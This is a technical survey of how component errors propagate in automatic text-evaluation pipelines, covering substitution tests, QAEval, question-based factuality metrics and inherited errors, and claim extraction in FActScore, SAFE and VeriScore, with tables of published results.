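A full substitution test of a two-step pipeline has four conditions, because each step can be left as it is or replaced with a perfect one. In the earlier example, texts A and B are 80% and 90% true, and the pipeline reported a gap of 5.9 points. Replacing both steps would give the true gap of 10. With only the claims replaced, the verifier would receive all 80 true and 20 false assertions of text A and accept 0.95 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 80. For text B it would accept 85.5 + 2 = 87.5, so the gap would be 7.5. With only the verifier replaced, the pipeline would report the true share of the generated claims, which is 79.5% for A and 87.4% for B, a gap of 7.9.

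| Gap between A and B, in points | Verifier as built | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Generated claims | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Perfect claims | 7.5 | 10.0 |

The pipeline loses 4.1 points in all. How much of that is the extractor's fault depends on which step the evaluator replaces first:

| Points blamed on | Extractor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Claims replaced first | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Verifier replaced first | 2.1 | 2.0 |

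How the loss is split between the extractor and the verifier depends on which is counted first, and either order is valid. The verifier accounts for most of the loss if it comes first, but slightly less than the extractor if it comes second. This is because the verifier shrinks any gap by a quarter, which removes 2.5 points if the gap is 10 and 2.0 points if the extractor has already reduced it to 7.9. Expressed as factors, the losses are the same in either order. The extractor multiplies the gap by 0.79 and the verifier multiplies it by 0.75, which leaves 10 × 0.79 × 0.75 = 5.9 points. This assumes the verifier has the same error rates on every set of claims, which may not be true of real verifiers.

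Published procedures usually fix an order. For each mistake, Ng replaces the output of the earliest component with a perfect one and attributes the mistake to that component if the final answer becomes right. Otherwise he moves on to the next component. A mistake that could be fixed by perfecting either of two components is therefore always attributed to the earlier one. In his lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, an invented face recognizer rises from 85% to 100% accuracy as perfect components replace the real ones in turn. Perfect face detection adds 5.9 points, and perfect eye segmentation adds 4 once face detection is already perfect. A developer who improved only the eye segmentation might gain less. Ng accepts that swapping the order of two components can change the results slightly, and regards either order as good guidance on where to work.

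Averaging over all possible orders avoids choosing one arbitrarily. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes this average, the Shapley value from game theory, for the same problem in forecasting. The average is 1.8 points for the extractor and 2.2 for the verifier. But it can hide disagreement, since two orders that nearly agree can have the same average as two that differ widely. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) makes this objection to Shapley values in a related statistical method. With only two steps, publishing all four cells is easy enough.

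A perfect component can also make the result worse. In the example, the pipeline gives text A 79.7%. A perfect verifier would lower that to 79.5%, further from the true 80%, because the verifier's errors were offsetting the extractor's. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) reports real cases in an image-captioning system with three components. A detector listed words for the objects and activities in a photograph, a language model turned the words into candidate captions, and a reranker chose one. Crowdworkers corrected each component's output for 1,000 images, and other workers rated the final captions.

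| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. Correcting only the detected activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions to 57.1%. In one photograph, the detector had wrongly listed a computer, and correcting this error made the caption worse. The language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a caption about a person instead.

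The ceiling can also stay the same while realized performance drops sharply. If text B has the long, tangled sentences described earlier, the realized gap falls from 5.9 to −1.0. The gap with perfect claims is still 7.5, because those claims contain no distortion. An evaluator who reported only the ceiling could not distinguish this pipeline from one that ranks the texts correctly.

### QAEval with human answers

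Deutsch and colleagues ran a four-cell test on QAEval, their question-based metric for summaries. QAEval first selects the noun phrases in a human-written reference summary as answers. A language model then writes a question for each answer from the sentence that contains it. Next, a question-answering model looks for the answer in the summary under test and returns either a short passage or nothing. Finally, a rule compares the passage with the original noun phrase, either by exact match or by the words they share. The score is the average over all questions, counting unanswered ones as 0. The first two steps are the generator, and the last two are the scorer.

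The scorer, a question-answering model, was the weak part. It was trained on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which half the questions can't be answered from the passage. On that data, it identified which questions were answerable with an F1 of 92.0. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found, and 100 is perfect.) To test the model on summaries, one author answered 2,900 generated questions by hand, using data from TAC'08, a 2008 competition in summarizing several documents at once. The model's F1 on these questions was 52.4.

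Part of that fall occurs because only 14.2% of the TAC'08 questions were answerable, and F1 drops when positive cases are rare. A model that was right on 92% of both answerable and unanswerable questions would have an F1 of 92 on SQuAD 2.0 but only about 77 on TAC'08. The remaining 25 points suggest that the summaries were harder for the model.

Verification by word overlap also gave correct answers too little credit. When the model and the human agreed that a question was answerable, the human judged 84.3% of the model's answers correct, but their average word-overlap score was only 47.2%. In one case, the expected answer was "The February assassination" and the model replied "The killing of Lebanon's former PM Rafiq Hariri". Both phrases describe the same event but share almost no words.

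Deutsch and colleagues then replaced the answering model, the verification rule or both with the human's work, and kept the generated questions throughout. They computed item-level Pearson correlations with expert ratings, on TAC'08 and on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles (CNN/DM):

| Answers from | Verification by | TAC'08 | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Word overlap | .31 | .21 |
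| Human | Word overlap | .43 | .15 |
| Model | Human | .44 | .25 |
| Human | Human | .58 | .22 |
| Pyramid Method | | .63 | – |

On TAC'08, QAEval comes close to the fully manual Pyramid Method when humans perform its second step. MoverScore, the best of the other automatic metrics, reached .42 on the same summaries. From these results, Deutsch and colleagues estimated that question-based metrics had high potential.

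The estimate rests on very little data. The TAC'08 figures come from four systems and ten inputs, so each is an average of ten correlations with four points apiece. Ignoring ties, the rank correlations in the same experiment imply that the automatic version ordered about 38 of the 60 pairs of summaries correctly and the fully human version about 48. No differences between correlations in the test were statistically significant. When Deutsch and colleagues ran the automatic version on all 58 systems and 48 inputs, with four reference summaries for each input instead of two, its correlation was .46 instead of .31, a larger difference than either human replacement made alone.

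The gain attributed to each human contribution also depends on the order in which they are added. Human answers raise Spearman's rank correlation by .05 if they are added first, but by .17 if human verification is already in place.

On CNN/DM the pattern is absent, and human answers lowered the correlation when word overlap was used to verify them. Deutsch and colleagues suggest that the answering model had less room to improve there, since its F1 for answerability was 75.3, and that the summaries were too similar to rank reliably. The first reason does not apply to verification, which was nearly as poor on CNN/DM as on TAC'08. The human judged 86.3% of the answers correct, while word overlap scored them at 52.0%. If correcting a weak step were enough to improve the overall result, human verification should have helped on both datasets.

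### Expert questions are not always better

The grid does not test question generation, the first half of QAEval. Deutsch and colleagues tested it separately on 58 systems and ten inputs, giving the same question-answering model either generated questions or ones that one of them had written by hand. The two sets of questions did about equally well on single summaries, but the generated questions did better at ranking systems, by at least .05 in Spearman correlation.

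The generated questions were clumsier. Where the expert wrote "Who filed a lawsuit seeking a new election?", the model put the date of the filing and the date of the planned inauguration first. Deutsch and colleagues found no clear cause in the data, but their best guess is that the extra words, which the expert had left out, helped the answering model find the right place in the summary. Performance with the generated questions exceeded the oracle ceiling, as defined above, which was measured with the expert's questions.

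A later experiment suggests the opposite. In *QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers wrote questions and answers about reference summaries, one pair for each small fact, such as who did something or when. Other workers then judged which of these facts appeared in summaries from ten systems. The researchers automated the first step with a smaller model trained to write such questions, and the second with GPT-4o. At the system level, the automatic scores had a Kendall correlation of .956 with the human scores when the questions were human-written, and .733 when they were generated. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so the drop means that six pairs were in the wrong order instead of one. For single summaries, the correlation fell from .630 to .549.

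The human questions in *QAPyramid* had an advantage that Deutsch and colleagues' expert did not. The human scores in *QAPyramid* come from judgements about those same questions, so a pipeline that uses them only has to reproduce the judgements. A pipeline that generates its own questions also has to ask about the same facts. In the QAEval experiment, the raters scored whole summaries without reference to anyone's questions. An upper bound measured with a perfect artifact is more informative when the human scores don't depend on that artifact.

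### Why QAEval ranked systems so well

Despite its weak scorer, the automatic QAEval had a system-level Pearson correlation of .90 on the full TAC'08 data, the same as the Pyramid Method. For single summaries, its correlation was .46, compared with .59 for the Pyramid Method. QAEval does better at the system level partly because random errors average out, as described earlier. Deutsch and colleagues count about 110 questions per summary and more than 5,000 per system.

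Averaging can bring QAEval's scores closer to what its questions measure, but it is unlikely to make a model better than trained annotators at finding a fact in a summary. Deutsch and colleagues therefore think the questions must also help. In their sample, 21% of the questions were about details that no Pyramid unit contained, such as the city where several churches were attacked. A wider set of facts, checked less accurately, could rank systems as well as a narrower set checked by experts.

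The 58 systems also differed a good deal in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. When Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, considered only pairs of systems with the small score differences that are common in practice, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgements was near 0. They did not report this for QAEval, but the ROUGE result is a reason not to rely on the .90 when two systems have similar scores.

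### What better verification achieved

If human verification raises QAEval's correlation, a better automatic verifier should too. Deutsch and Roth (2022) tested this in *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. They compared exact match and word overlap with two learned methods: BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, and LERC, a model trained on 40,000 human judgements of whether two answers agree. They also tested a version of QAEval without verification, which gave credit for any answer. They used data from TAC'08 and SummEval, the set of human ratings behind the earlier CNN/DM results. In the table, accuracy is the share of 200 hand-labelled answer pairs that the method classified correctly, and the other columns are Kendall correlations with human ratings.

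| Verification | TAC'08: accuracy | Systems | Summaries | SummEval: accuracy | Systems | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | .63 | .37 | – | .70 | .26 |
| Exact match | 64.5% | .74 | .29 | 78.5% | .77 | .19 |
| Word overlap | 84.0% | .68 | .36 | 79.5% | .77 | .22 |
| BERTScore | 81.0% | .68 | .38 | 79.5% | .77 | .26 |
| LERC | 85.0% | .68 | .39 | 88.0% | .80 | .24 |

A verifier's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the metric. On TAC'08, exact match was by far the least accurate verifier, but it produced the best ranking of systems and the worst ranking of individual summaries. This may be because exact match rejects many correct paraphrases but also nearly all the spurious answers that the question-answering model produces when the summary doesn't contain an answer. The rejected paraphrases lower every system's score similarly over thousands of questions, but they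 can change how a single summary ranks because it has far fewer questions.

On SummEval, leaving out verification was statistically as good as the best method. Deutsch and Roth attribute this to the summaries' consistency with the source, which human raters had scored 4.7 out of 5. If a summary rarely contains false statements, an answer found in it is usually right, so there are few wrong answers for a verifier to detect.

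These results leave the high ceiling on TAC'08 largely untested, because LERC was only one point more accurate than word overlap on that dataset. Switching from word overlap to LERC raised the Kendall correlation there from .36 to .39, whereas human verification had raised it from .26 to .42. On SummEval, LERC was 8.5 points more accurate, and the correlation for single summaries rose by .02. The small human experiment had shown the same gain on CNN/DM, so the substitution test correctly predicted that a better verifier would hardly matter there.

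Deutsch and Roth also tested FEQA, a metric that writes questions from the summary and answers them from the source document. Word overlap classified 91.0% of its answer pairs correctly. However, FEQA's Pearson correlation with human ratings of consistency was only .20, below the .25 of ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs. Since verification was so accurate, most of FEQA's weakness must come from other steps, such as choosing questions or finding answers.

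### Correct earlier steps in ASCENT

The largest gap between the two kinds of result comes from a test of medical reasoning. *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides exam questions about patients into the stages of a consultation, such as the history, the physical examination and the laboratory results. At each stage a model names the disorders it suspects. Normally the prompt includes the clinicians' conclusions from the earlier stages. In a second version, called rollout, it includes the model's own earlier conclusions instead. The best model tested was o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, and its F1 fell from .72 to .10 in rollout. The F1 of an open model with 32 billion parameters, trained on *ASCENT* data, fell from .54 to .01.

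The earlier conclusions belong to the system under test, not to the evaluation, so they are not intermediate artifacts. In other respects, the set-up is the same as an oracle ceiling. The scores of .72 and .54 measure performance when a model always starts from correct earlier work, which it would not have in use.

Choi and colleagues attribute the collapse to error propagation. o3-mini made a mistake in 275 of 305 cases and never recovered at a later stage in any of them. But two of their other results suggest that error propagation is not the whole explanation. o3-mini's score fell from .66 to .14 even at the first scored stage, where there is no earlier conclusion to get wrong because the opening complaint comes without one. And when they replaced the latest correct conclusion with a wrong or misleading one in 75 cases, o3-mini's F1 dropped by at most .05. Some other difference between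 the two versions, perhaps in the prompt or the scoring, may therefore account for much of the fall. Running the first stage under both versions with identical prompts would show how much, since any difference that remained there could not come from earlier mistakes.

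## Questions generated from the text being tested

QAEval's questions come from a human-written summary, so the details in them are normally true. Metrics for finding false statements generate their questions from the summary being tested, so the questions can repeat its errors. The four best-known metrics of this kind, FEQA, QAGS, QuestEval and QAFactEval, date from 2020 to 2022 and use models with fewer than a billion parameters.

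### From a summary to a score

Suppose an article reports that the Knicks beat the Rockets, but the summary has them beating the Bucks. The first step, *answer selection*, picks phrases in the summary to check, usually names and other noun phrases. One of them is "the Bucks". A model then writes a question that this phrase would answer, such as "Who did the Knicks beat?" Some metrics next apply a *filter*. The answering model tries the question on the summary, and the metric drops the question if the original phrase doesn't come back. The model then answers the remaining questions from the article, and a rule compares each answer (here "the Rockets") with the phrase from the summary. The score is the average similarity:

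y = (1/n) × Σ sim(A(qᵢ, D), aᵢ)

where aᵢ is one of the n phrases, qᵢ is the question about it, A(qᵢ, D) is the model's answer from the document D, and sim measures how well the two answers match.

The metrics differ mainly in the models they use for each step. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) hide each phrase in turn, have a model turn the rest of the sentence into a question, and compare answers by shared words. They checked 100 question-answer pairs by hand and found that about 94% of the questions were sound and that the answering model behaved correctly on 78%. QAGS works similarly. *QuestEval* (2021) lets the answering model return "unanswerable". To detect omissions, it also generates questions from the article and answers them from the summary.

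Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, chose the parts of their metric by experiment. They measured balanced accuracy at deciding whether a summary was entirely consistent with its source, and changed one part at a time:

| Change to QAFactEval | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.5 |
| Ask about named entities only | 66.4 |
| Use the weakest question generator | 67.0 |
| Use the weakest answering model | 75.7 |
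| Compare answers by exact match | 68.4 |
| Remove the filter | 73.8 |
| Stop scoring unanswerable questions as 0 | 72.1 |

The choice of question generator mattered far more than the choice of answering model. The best generator copied most of its wording from the summary and wrote the longest questions, about 17 words on average, compared with 10 for the others. QAFactEval scored 77.8 on the test set, compared with 68.2 for QuestEval.

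### Inherited error

Wang and colleagues saw *localization*, or locating the errors in a summary, as one of the advantages of QAGS. Other researchers used such metrics to correct summaries, but nobody had systematically measured how well the metrics located errors. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) did so in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* and found that the metrics did it badly.

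In the main example, a summary says that someone has collected matchbox labels "for the past 15 years". The article supports the matchbox labels but not the 15 years. To check "matchbox labels", the generator writes "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article doesn't mention anyone collecting anything for 15 years, so a careful answering model returns "unanswerable", and the metric marks a true detail as false. The question contains an *inherited error*, an error in the tested output that the generator copies into the artifact. The filter can't remove the question because it tests the question against the summary, which contains the same false detail.

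An error that questions inherit from the summary becomes harder to locate, but the verdict on the whole summary can still be right. Four short questions about the Harwick summary gave a score of 0.75, and the only mismatch pointed to the wrong month, May. Suppose instead that every question repeated as much of the summary as possible, as in "Who will close the Mill Street bridge for repairs until May?" The three questions about true details would become unanswerable because they contain the wrong month, and the fourth would still fail, so the score would be 0 and a user couldn't tell where the error is. But if the pass mark were 0.7, the summary would wrongly pass with the short questions and rightly fail with the long ones.

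Questions can inherit errors only from a summary that contains them, so inherited errors never cause an error-free summary to fail. In the expression a·s + (1 − a)·l, l is the chance of a right verdict despite a bad question. It is close to 1 for the summary as a whole and close to 0 for the summary's true details. Inherited errors still make graded scores less accurate, because a summary with one error can score as badly as a summary with four.

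### Tests on CLIFF and GD21

Kamoi and colleagues used two collections of machine-written news summaries, CLIFF and GD21, in which people labelled individual words as consistent or inconsistent with the source. The GD21 test set has 46 summaries of articles from XSum, a set of BBC stories with one-sentence summaries. CLIFF has 150 summaries of articles from XSum and 150 from CNN/DM.

They compared QuestEval and QAFactEval with two simpler designs. The exact-match baseline flags any noun, number, adjective or pronoun in the summary that does not occur in the article. DAE checks whether the article supports each grammatical link between two words of the summary. It is an *entailment* method, meaning that it tests directly whether one text supports another, without asking a question. These are the F1 scores for finding false phrases, counting only the phrases that both question-based metrics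 scored:

| | GD21 | CLIFF, CNN/DM | CLIFF, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | .30 | .27 | .64 |
| DAE | .32 | .20 | .78 |
| QuestEval | .19 | .06 | .45 |
| QAFactEval | .21 | .13 | .49 |

The exact-match baseline beat both question-based metrics on all three datasets, although its lead over QAFactEval on GD21 was not statistically significant. For whole summaries, however, the question-based metrics did better than both baselines on GD21, about as well on CNN/DM and worse on XSum.

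QuestEval's F1 scores are barely better than those of a rule that flags every phrase. False phrases made up 9.9%, 1.9% and 28.1% of the three full test sets, and at those rates the rule would score about .18, .04 and .44.

Questions often repeated errors from the summaries being tested. In the XSum part of CLIFF, 93.1% of QAFactEval's questions about flawed summaries repeated at least one *extrinsic* error, which is information that the source lacks. Another 6.0% repeated only *intrinsic* errors, which combine the source's own information wrongly. For QuestEval, which writes shorter questions, the figures were 44.8% and 3.6%. On CNN/DM, QAFactEval's figures were 11.1% and 34.2%. A question counted if it copied even one word of an error, such as a preposition from a false phrase, so some of these questions may have been harmless.

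The evidence that inherited errors caused the poor localization is mixed. Kamoi and colleagues took the phrases that were true and measured how many of them QAFactEval marked as true:

| The question repeats | GD21 | CLIFF, CNN/DM | CLIFF, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extrinsic error | 7.7% | 65.4% | 63.8% |
| Only intrinsic errors | 29.2% | 82.0% | 40.0% |
| No error | 29.3% | 92.8% | 65.4% |

On CNN/DM, questions with an extrinsic error did 27 points worse than clean ones. On XSum, where nearly every question about a flawed summary inherited an error, the difference was less than 2 points. On GD21, QAFactEval rejected 71% of the true phrases even when the question was clean, so inherited errors can't be the only problem. Part of the cause may be the cut-off between true and false, which Kamoi and colleagues set to give the best F1 on separate validation data. If the scores carry little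 information, the best cut-off for F1 is one that flags most phrases. The comparison between clean and flawed questions is also uncontrolled, since many clean questions come from flawless summaries, which may be easier to check.

### Short questions and long ones

A generator could avoid inherited errors by leaving details out, but then the question may have several right answers. One summary in the study correctly names Cambridgeshire as a place with heavy rain. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" has only one answer in the summary, but the article also mentions heavy rain elsewhere, so the answering model might reasonably reply "Norfolk and Lincolnshire". The metric would then mark Cambridgeshire as false.

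Fabbri and colleagues give an example in which the extra words help. A summary reports that the pundit Paul Merson is unhappy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. A short, fluent question, "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", got the answer "he shouldn't have been in the squad", which scored 0.30. A clumsier question that also mentioned the England squad and last week got "Townsend's call-up", which scored 1.00.

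Long questions are more likely to inherit errors from the summary, while short ones are more likely to be ambiguous. An ambiguous question can cause a flawless summary to fail, but an inherited error can't, because a flawless summary has no errors to inherit. This explains why long questions work better for evaluating whole summaries, even though they are bad for locating errors.

To test whether better questions would solve the problem, Kamoi and colleagues wrote 2,186 questions themselves, about 793 phrases in 150 CLIFF summaries (120 from XSum and 30 from CNN/DM). For each phrase they wrote the shortest question that picked it out unambiguously in the summary, the longest reasonable question, and often some in between. For a summary reporting that the government has given £3m to plans for a new hospital in Somerset, the shortest question about the hospital was "What does the plan propose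 to build?", and the longest also mentioned the government and the £3m. They then ran the human questions through QAFactEval's unchanged answering model and comparison rule.

Short, intermediate and long human questions all located errors about as well as the generated questions, and longer ones inherited more errors. Only an oracle did significantly better. It used the highest-scoring question for each true phrase and the lowest-scoring question for each false phrase. No deployed metric can choose questions this way, because it would need the labels it is supposed to predict.

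Kamoi and colleagues conclude from the oracle's success that a question of the right length exists for most phrases. But the oracle uses the label to choose each question, so it can succeed by chance. If the answering model gave random scores to three questions per phrase, the highest score for a true phrase would beat the lowest score for a false phrase 95% of the time. Questions about the same phrase tend to get similar scores, so chance probably contributed less here, but they did not measure how much. One control would be to apply the same selection to three questions of equal length. If the gain were just as large, length would not explain it.

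### Is the problem fundamental?

Kamoi and colleagues conclude that question-based metrics have "fundamental" problems that stronger models cannot fix, and recommend using entailment instead. They argue that a long question and its answer contain almost the whole sentence, so checking the pair is already a weak form of entailment. Comparing answers adds another step that can fail. The main reason to accept that step was to locate errors within the text, which the metrics fail to do.

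Their experiments only partly support the recommendation. DAE was far better at localization on XSum, but its training data included human-labelled XSum summaries (not the ones in the test). On CNN/DM, DAE did worse than exact match. For whole summaries, Fabbri and colleagues found that QAFactEval scored slightly higher than the best entailment metric (77.8 to 75.7). A combination of the two approaches, trained on labelled examples, scored 79.5.

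The human-written questions are good evidence that a better question writer, such as a stronger model, will not help if it sees only the summary. To leave out the false details, the writer would have to know which ones were false, and so would already have done the checking.

The evidence about answering models is weaker, because the study used the same one throughout. Kamoi and colleagues cite Fabbri and colleagues' finding that the answering model matters little, but that finding concerns verdicts on whole summaries, where inherited errors do no harm. Kamoi and colleagues also argue that even an ideal model would return "unanswerable" to a question with a false detail. These models learn to respond that way, but a different one could reply "matchbox labels, but the article doesn't say for how long". Likewise, a model that listed every place with heavy rain would include Cambridgeshire.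 Both problems depend on requiring the model to give one short answer or none.

When Fabbri and colleagues made their model answer every question, accuracy fell from 77.5 to 72.1. They explain that a wrong phrase may appear in the article in another context, and the model may return it as its best guess, which counts as a match.

*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) breaks a text into minimal question-answer pairs, each of which links a verb or similar word to one detail. Instead of having a model answer the questions, it has an entailment model or LLM judge whether the source supports each pair. One summary in the paper's data mentions "a man who died of measles", although the article says the cause of death is not yet clear. A conventional generator writes "Who died of measles?", and the true detail that a man died is marked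 as false. The paper's method produces the pair "Who died? A man", which the article supports, and a separate pair about measles, which it doesn't. The summary scores 7/12 with these pairs and 1/5 with conventional questions.

This avoids both problems in the trade-off. The questions are too short to repeat much of the summary, and any ambiguity in them does no harm because the judge sees the intended answer. When people labelled the pairs, the resulting scores correlated at .73 with human comparisons of summaries, compared with .20 for conventional questions. With GPT-4o as the judge, the correlation was .54. The sample was only 37 pairs of summaries, and conventional questions had the higher correlation on 16 pairs of biographies.

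The question format may even help. When Cattan and colleagues turned the pairs into plain statements, such as "John ate something", a judge's balanced accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.3 points, although a small model did the rewriting and may have introduced errors. Kamoi and colleagues' conclusion therefore applies to open questions that a model must answer without seeing the expected answer, but not to every use of questions. Their preference for entailment is better supported, since Cattan and colleagues' method also relies on it.

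### Questions fixed in advance

Questions written before an answer exists cannot inherit errors from it. *EXAM* (Sander and Dietz, 2021) uses such questions to evaluate systems that compile an overview article on a topic, such as Darwin's theory of evolution. It takes 2,320 multiple-choice questions on 131 topics from school textbooks, and the systems have no access to them. A question-answering model answers the questions using only the compiled article, and the score is the share it gets right. The resulting ranking of systems had a Spearman correlation of about .74 with official rankings based on human relevance judgements, while the correlation for ROUGE was near zero.

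The metric checks only what the questions cover. An article that gets the date of Darwin's voyage wrong doesn't lose points unless a question depends on the date, and an article full of irrelevant or invented material can still score well. Sander and Dietz suggest limiting the length of the articles to discourage padding. They also propose dividing each system's score by the textbook chapter's score, because some questions may be too hard for the answering model whatever the article contains. The result can exceed 1 if the system's article states the facts more plainly than the textbook does.

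FEQA and similar metrics generate questions from the text being tested, so the questions can cover anything in it, including fabrications that no textbook author would anticipate. For the same reason, the questions can themselves contain false details.

### Metrics built on large language models

LLMs write more fluent questions than the models of 2020 to 2022, but a fluent question can still inherit an error from the text being tested. Current summarizers also make fewer errors than the ones used for CLIFF and GD21, so questions generated from their summaries should inherit fewer. But as Cattan and colleagues point out, the remaining errors are more localized, so it matters more to find exactly where they are.

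Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, tested two ways of generating questions for TREQA, their metric for comparing translations of literary paragraphs. In one version, the question generator sees only the original or a reference translation, so its questions cannot inherit errors from the translations being tested. In the other, it also sees those translations and can write questions about the differences between them.

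With a reference available, seeing the translations raised GPT-4o's agreement with expert preferences from 59.4% to 65.0% on one dataset, but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 63.3% to 58.3%. On a second dataset, seeing the translations helped in all nine comparisons, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. Fernandes and colleagues list inherited errors among the causes of TREQA's failures, but do not report how often these errors occurred.

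The expected answers had a related problem. A generator that saw the translations often copied its answers from whichever came first, even though the prompt told it to use the original passage. Accuracy rose sharply when the better translation came first and fell below chance when the worse one did. This bias shrank when a separate model answered each question again from the original or the reference.

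*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to writing questions from the summary, this time with LLMs of 8 and 32 billion parameters. Evaluators judged 98% of a sample of questions answerable from the source document, but the paper does not report this result separately for questions from flawed summaries, and it does not test localization.

Localization matters in *LongSumEval* because a model uses the metric's output to revise the summary. For each mismatch, the model receives the question and the "correct" answer from the document. If the question repeats an error from the summary, that answer may be "UNANSWERABLE" even though the detail in question is true, and the model may delete the detail. Revision raised the consistency scores of weak summaries by 28% to 47%, but those scores came from the same metric that guided the revisions. They would not necessarily fall if revision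 removed true details.

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) has an LLM describe each error in free text instead of using questions. It argues that question-answer pairs, highlighted phrases and atomic facts all restrict which errors a metric can represent. For the matchbox summary, the description could be that the article does not mention 15 years. But a list of errors leaves out the correct details, so it cannot by itself show what share of a text is true.

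## Claims extracted from a text before fact-checking

A claim-based metric can report what share of a text is true, which a list of errors can't. FActScore set out the usual procedure in 2023. In 2024, SAFE (Wei, Yang and colleagues) and VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer) changed parts of it.

### From a text to a percentage

All three metrics first use a language model to split the text into short claims. Each claim has to make sense on its own, because nobody can check "He won it in 1921" without knowing who won what. *Decontextualization* replaces pronouns with names and restores missing details. SAFE does this in a separate step, while VeriScore writes self-contained claims from the start and keeps details of time and place (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026, *TriQua*).

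Next, a search finds evidence for each claim. FActScore retrieves passages from a trusted source such as Wikipedia, and SAFE searches the web with Google. A verifier then marks each claim as supported or unsupported, and the score is the *precision*:

P = S / N

where S is the number of supported claims and N is the number of claims that the extractor wrote. VeriScore leaves out opinions and other statements that no source could confirm, so they count in neither number.

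Even a short text takes a lot of checking. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) counts 26 to 41 claims in FActScore biographies of 110 to 150 words. At five documents per claim, each biography needs 130 to 205 checks. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 36 searches per text for FActScore, 107 for SAFE and 19 for VeriScore.

Because a text can score high on precision, P, by saying little, SAFE also sets a target number of facts, K, and computes recall, R, as the number of supported facts, S, divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. The combined score is F1@K = 2PR / (P + R). VeriScore later adopted the same idea.

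### The extractor sets the denominator

N depends on how finely the extractor splits the text. In the Harwick summary, only the month is wrong. If k of the N claims contain the wrong month, and the verifier makes no mistakes, the score is 1 − k/N:

| How the extractor splits the summary | N | k | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim about the closure, one about the corrosion | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Five overlapping claims, two of which mention the month | 5 | 2 | 0.60 |
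| Four separate claims, as before | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Six claims, with the corrosion, its location and the number of supports separate | 6 | 1 | 0.83 |

Every row scores the same summary. Precision is a weighted average in which each detail's weight is the number of claims the extractor writes about it. Splitting claims more finely tends to raise the score of a flawed text, because a claim with one error usually splits into one false claim and several true ones.

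F1@K can change even if precision does not. If K is 16 and an extractor produces 10 claims, 8 of them supported, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1@K is 0.62. An extractor that produces 20 claims, 16 of them supported, has the same precision, but its recall is 1 and its F1@K is 0.89.

Splitting a text too finely can also produce trivial claims. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, had a model split claims that were already minimal. The model split "The String is a collection of poetry" into "String exists", "String is a collection" and "The collection is composed of poetry". Claims like "String exists" are almost always true, so they raise the score of any text.

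VeriScore extracts larger claims, so one wrong detail can make a whole claim fail. From a sentence about France, it extracts the single claim that the population was 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 0. Liu and colleagues' metric, TriQua, stores the population as a core statement and attaches the year and the exclusion as "qualifiers". The verifier receives all three parts together but marks each one separately, so the same sentence scores 2/3.

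Liu and colleagues compared the metric with human scores for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. With their largest Qwen model, the average difference between the two scores was 0.082 when the metric counted each qualifier separately and 0.092 when it counted each full claim once. The human score was the share of atomic facts that annotators found to be supported, so a metric that counts pieces of a similar size has an advantage in this comparison, whether or not that size is best.

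### Five extraction faults

An extractor can also get the content of the claims wrong. These are the effects on the Harwick summary, again with a perfect verifier:

| Fault | What the extractor does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Writes four claims, one with the wrong month | 3/4 |
| Omission | Leaves out the claim about the month | 3/3 |
| Invention | Adds "The bridge will close on Monday" | 3/5 |
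| Loss of context | Writes "The closure is for repairs" without naming the bridge, so the search finds a different closure | 2/4 |
| Redundancy | Puts the wrong month in two claims | 3/5 |
| Silent correction | Writes "March" instead of "May" | 4/4 |

Claim extraction can omit information deliberately. The prompt in *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), a system for splitting statements and repairing the results, has the model split "A because B" into two claims, A and B. The sentence "The council closed the bridge because of a strike" would then pass fact-checking if the closure and the strike both happened, even if the strike was not the reason for the closure.

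Invented claims often come from misread grammar. Wanner and colleagues tested a method that parses a sentence and has a language model turn the pieces into fluent claims. Given a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees, it produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree".

Loss of context can change what a claim asserts. Tran and colleagues describe a statement that a Facebook post says 11 photos are from the 1918 flu pandemic. FActScore's prompt weakened the link to the post, which matters because the post could exist even if the photos don't date from 1918. Restoring lost context is also risky, because the extractor has to add words. Liu and colleagues found that some of VeriScore's claims contained information that was not in the text.

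Redundant claims give some details extra weight. FActScore's prompt tends to produce claims that build on one another, so a false detail in one claim reappears in the next. Liu and colleagues found that their own method also repeated facts. From a sentence about two trophies that Ronaldo won at Corinthians, it twice extracted the fact that he played for the club. They now count such repeats once.

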